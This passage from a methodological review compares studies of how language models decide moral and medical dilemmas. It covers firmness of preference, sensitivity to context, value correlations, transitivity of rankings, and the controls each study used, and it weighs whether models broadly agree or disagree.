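The decisions behind these estimates were fairly stable. In a check on three models, rewording the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% for rerunning the original text. Reversing the values at stake changed 23%, so those sentences did influence the decisions. However, the two options appeared in the same order in every run of a case, so repeated runs do not cancel out any preference for the option in one position.

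The study is better evidence that some models decide differently from this group of physicians than it is of which value any one model puts first, because the labels are less reliable than the decisions. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less, with a Kendall's tau of 0.79.

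### Differences in strength of preference

Two models can favour the same side of a dilemma but differ in how firmly they favour it. Most models were very firm on medical cases. Chandak and colleagues tested 12 models, and 11 of them never changed their recommendation across ten runs of the typical case. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose one option, the models still recommended one in about 99% of replies, so the instruction does not explain their firmness.

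*Who Gets the Kidney?*, a study led by Hadi Hosseini of Penn State University, reports similar firmness. The researchers gave chatbots pairs of hypothetical patients from earlier studies of people. Some pairs differed in one trait, such as age or drinking habits, and others in several. The chatbots often let a single trait decide where people balanced several, and they rarely took the option of flipping a coin. Penn State's summary compares the chatbots with people but gives no figures for individual models, so it is evidence of a habit the models share, not of how they differ.

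In Sauter and Schirmer's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters chose each action between 40% and 60% of the time in 17% of dilemmas, compared with about 6% for the proprietary models. Some of the small models may be reacting to the form of the prompt rather than undecided, but the figures suggest that comparisons of small and large models will often show a difference in firmness, even when both lean the same way.

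### Differences in sensitivity to context

Sauter and Schirmer also tested whether morally relevant details change a model's verdicts. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. One variation spells out the benefits of the killing, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

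All three variations pushed nearly every model towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large in models that usually followed the rules as in those that often broke them. Two models that give the same verdicts on the original dilemmas can therefore disagree when the circumstances change. Most models responded most to the added benefits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and to personal relationships. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, relationships had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, and benefits the smallest, at 8.3.

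The shared direction of these shifts is well supported, but differences in their size are less certain. When the researchers spelled out the benefits, Qwen3-8B shifted by 17.5 points and GPT-5.1 by 5.3, a gap of about 12. With reasoning turned on, the shifts were 11.6 and 6.2, a gap of about 5, so more than half of the original difference depended on the reasoning setting.

The study also had no control that added irrelevant details. The variations about benefits and suffering lengthened the average scenario by 10 to 12 words, so some of the shift could come from the extra text. Spelling out the benefits can also add facts. In the hostage case, the added text states that killing the leader could prevent further crimes by the gang, so models might respond differently because their estimates of how many crimes it would prevent differ. The family variation is cleaner, since it adds only one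 or two words on average. On that variation, Qwen3-8B shifted by 6.1 points and GPT-5.1 by 4.7, a small difference.

### Nearly identical totals

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest convergence. (This is not the Huang who studied yes-or-no bias.) The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. Each action expressed one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security or power. In one example, a mother learns that her former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to clarify what they had agreed.

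Five American and five Chinese models answered questions in five prompt wordings, though Grok 4 answered only a tenth of the questions. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, then correlated the ten totals for each pair of models. Every pair correlated at 0.99 or more, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Two models' totals can match even when their verdicts differ. Suppose two models have the same preferences among values, and in every question these lead each model to choose the four actions with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the models choose independently, they will pick the same action only 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), but their totals over 15,000 questions will be almost identical. The real models answered at temperature zero and were probably much steadier than this, but their totals still do not show whether they chose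 the same actions in the same situations. Huang and colleagues have published their raw results, so other researchers could check this question by question.

The contrast with people is also overstated, because each person answered only about 107 scenario questions, while each model answered 15,000. The typical error in the share for each value is therefore about 3 percentage points for a person and about 0.2 points for a model. The extra noise in people's shares lowers the correlations between people. A fairer test would draw 107 answers at random from each model and correlate the resulting totals.

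Huang and colleagues kept responses from 47 people, and the average of those responses correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. This is consistent with the models broadly sharing ordinary views about what makes good advice. Some of the actions may also be worse advice than others, whatever value they express.

### What a coherent ranking shows

A model seems more likely to have a moral stance if it ranks violations consistently. If it judges cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, it should also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty. Wasson and colleagues tested this property, called *transitivity*, by asking models to compare seven kinds of violation in pairs.

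Seven violations make 21 pairs, and there are 2,097,152 ways to choose one violation from each pair. Only 5,040 of these, or 0.24%, fit a single ranking, so a model that chose at random would almost never produce one that did. In the experiment, 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking, so something systematic must have guided many of them. This coherence is evidence of a stance, because a settled view would explain why so many separate choices fit together. The evidence was often weak, however, because the model favoured the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight of the 60 sets.

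The systematic influence could also be something non-moral, such as length, since a model that always chose the longer description would produce a perfect ranking. Wasson and colleagues' results contain a real example. At one level of severity, Llama 4's choices formed a perfect ranking with violations of sanctity as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. When the researchers reversed the order within each pair, its choices again formed a perfect ranking, but with disloyalty as the worst and violations of sanctity as the least bad. The two rankings differ on 20 of the 21 pairs. On those pairs, Llama 4 must have favoured the same answer number both times, although the reversal meant that number referred to the other violation.

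Coherence is good evidence of a stance only if the same ranking appears when the form of the question changes. GPT-5.2 came closest to meeting this standard. Its choices fitted a ranking in 10 of 12 sets, and at two of the six severity levels it gave the same ranking in both presentation orders. DeepSeek's choices fitted a ranking in nine sets.

The published rankings also allow a small null comparison between these two models at the four severity levels where both had a ranking in both presentation orders. On average, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ordered 3 of the 21 pairs differently, while reversing the presentation order changed 1.5 pairs within the same model. The excess is about 1.5 pairs, or 7% of the 21 pairs, so the two steadiest models had very similar rankings. The strength of their preferences differed more. GPT-5.2 favoured its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in six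 of its 12 sets, and DeepSeek did so in none.

This similarity may not reflect a shared ranking of values. Human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so the models may have agreed about the examples without agreeing on the principles behind them.

### Controls in the six studies

| Study | Repeated runs | Several forms | Counterbalancing | Non-answers | Same-question check |
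|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None reported | Neutral and slanted versions, treated as separate scenarios | Not needed for open replies | Scored refusals with other replies and also sorted them by type | None reported |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Ten per form and order | Three | Both orders | Entered 0.5 when a form produced no valid answer | Manual review of the variations |
| Chandak and colleagues | Ten | Rewordings, on three models | One random order per case | Recorded refusals and tested an unforced version | Physicians reviewed every case |
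| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Not stated in Penn State's summary | One trait, several traits and a coin-flip version | Not stated in the summary | Offered a coin flip | Reused cases from studies of people |
| Huang and colleagues | None for the main scenario results | Five wordings | No rotation of options reported | Forced choice | Experts matched actions to values in 50 questions |
| Wasson and colleagues | Not needed, because they read the answer probabilities directly | One wording | Both orders | Excluded other answers, which had under 2% of the probability on average | Used human classifications without testing whether models shared them |

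The checks in the final column are the weakest. They cover the text of the dilemmas or the labels on the options, but none tests whether the models assumed the same facts. Any of the differences in verdicts could therefore still come partly from different factual assumptions.

### The case for broad convergence

Models agree on most cases researchers give them, including 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to create conflicts between values and counted chance differences as disagreement, but most models still diverged substantially in less than a quarter of the scenarios.

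Models also converge on hard cases. Most of the models Sauter and Schirmer tested tended to follow the rules in dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had written to be hard, and nearly all of them moved in the same direction when the context changed. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek come from companies in different countries, but their rankings of moral violations differed only slightly more than each model's own rankings did when the order changed. This much agreement is not surprising, since many companies train their models on similar text and reward similar behaviour.

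One objection is that averaging can make models seem to agree more than they do. This applies well to the correlations of 0.99 and to the nearly identical rankings that Wasson and colleagues obtained by averaging. It applies less to Madur's results and the comparison of GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek, which match the models case by case or pair by pair. Another objection is that models may agree because they share habits, such as a preference for inaction. Counterbalancing the order does not rule this out if the rule-following option usually involves doing nothing.

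### The case for lasting divergence

Models that agree overall can still have real disagreements about particular dilemmas, and a few such disagreements have survived demanding tests. In the best-supported example, Gemini 3 Flash ordered the dilemmas in Huang's yes-or-no study differently from other frontier models, in both ratings and free-text answers. The footbridge dilemma is another good candidate, because GPT-4o and o3-mini still differed on it when the prompt described the scene.

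Differences also appear across larger sets of dilemmas. The 14-point gap in rule-breaking between OpenAI's models and the largest DeepSeek models is too large to be random variation, and probably too large to come entirely from answering habits. Judging by their choices in the medical cases, four models gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did, and the models furthest from the physicians were mostly the same after the cases were relabelled.

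These examples come from small or unusual sets of dilemmas. Huang's main analysis used 18 dilemmas, the footbridge is a single famous case, and Chandak and colleagues deliberately chose medical cases on which reasonable physicians disagree. The results therefore show real disagreements on the dilemmas tested, but not how often models would disagree about the moral questions that users ask.

The two cases are compatible, because one concerns most dilemmas and the other a minority of hard ones. The strongest evidence is that models reach different verdicts on some of those hard dilemmas. There is also good evidence that models differ in how strongly they prefer one side, especially when small models are compared with large ones, but models that differ in this way may still favour the same side. The evidence that models differ in their sensitivity to context is weaker. Researchers could strengthen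 it by repeating Sauter and Schirmer's experiment with irrelevant additions of the same length, and with reasoning turned on for every model that supports it.
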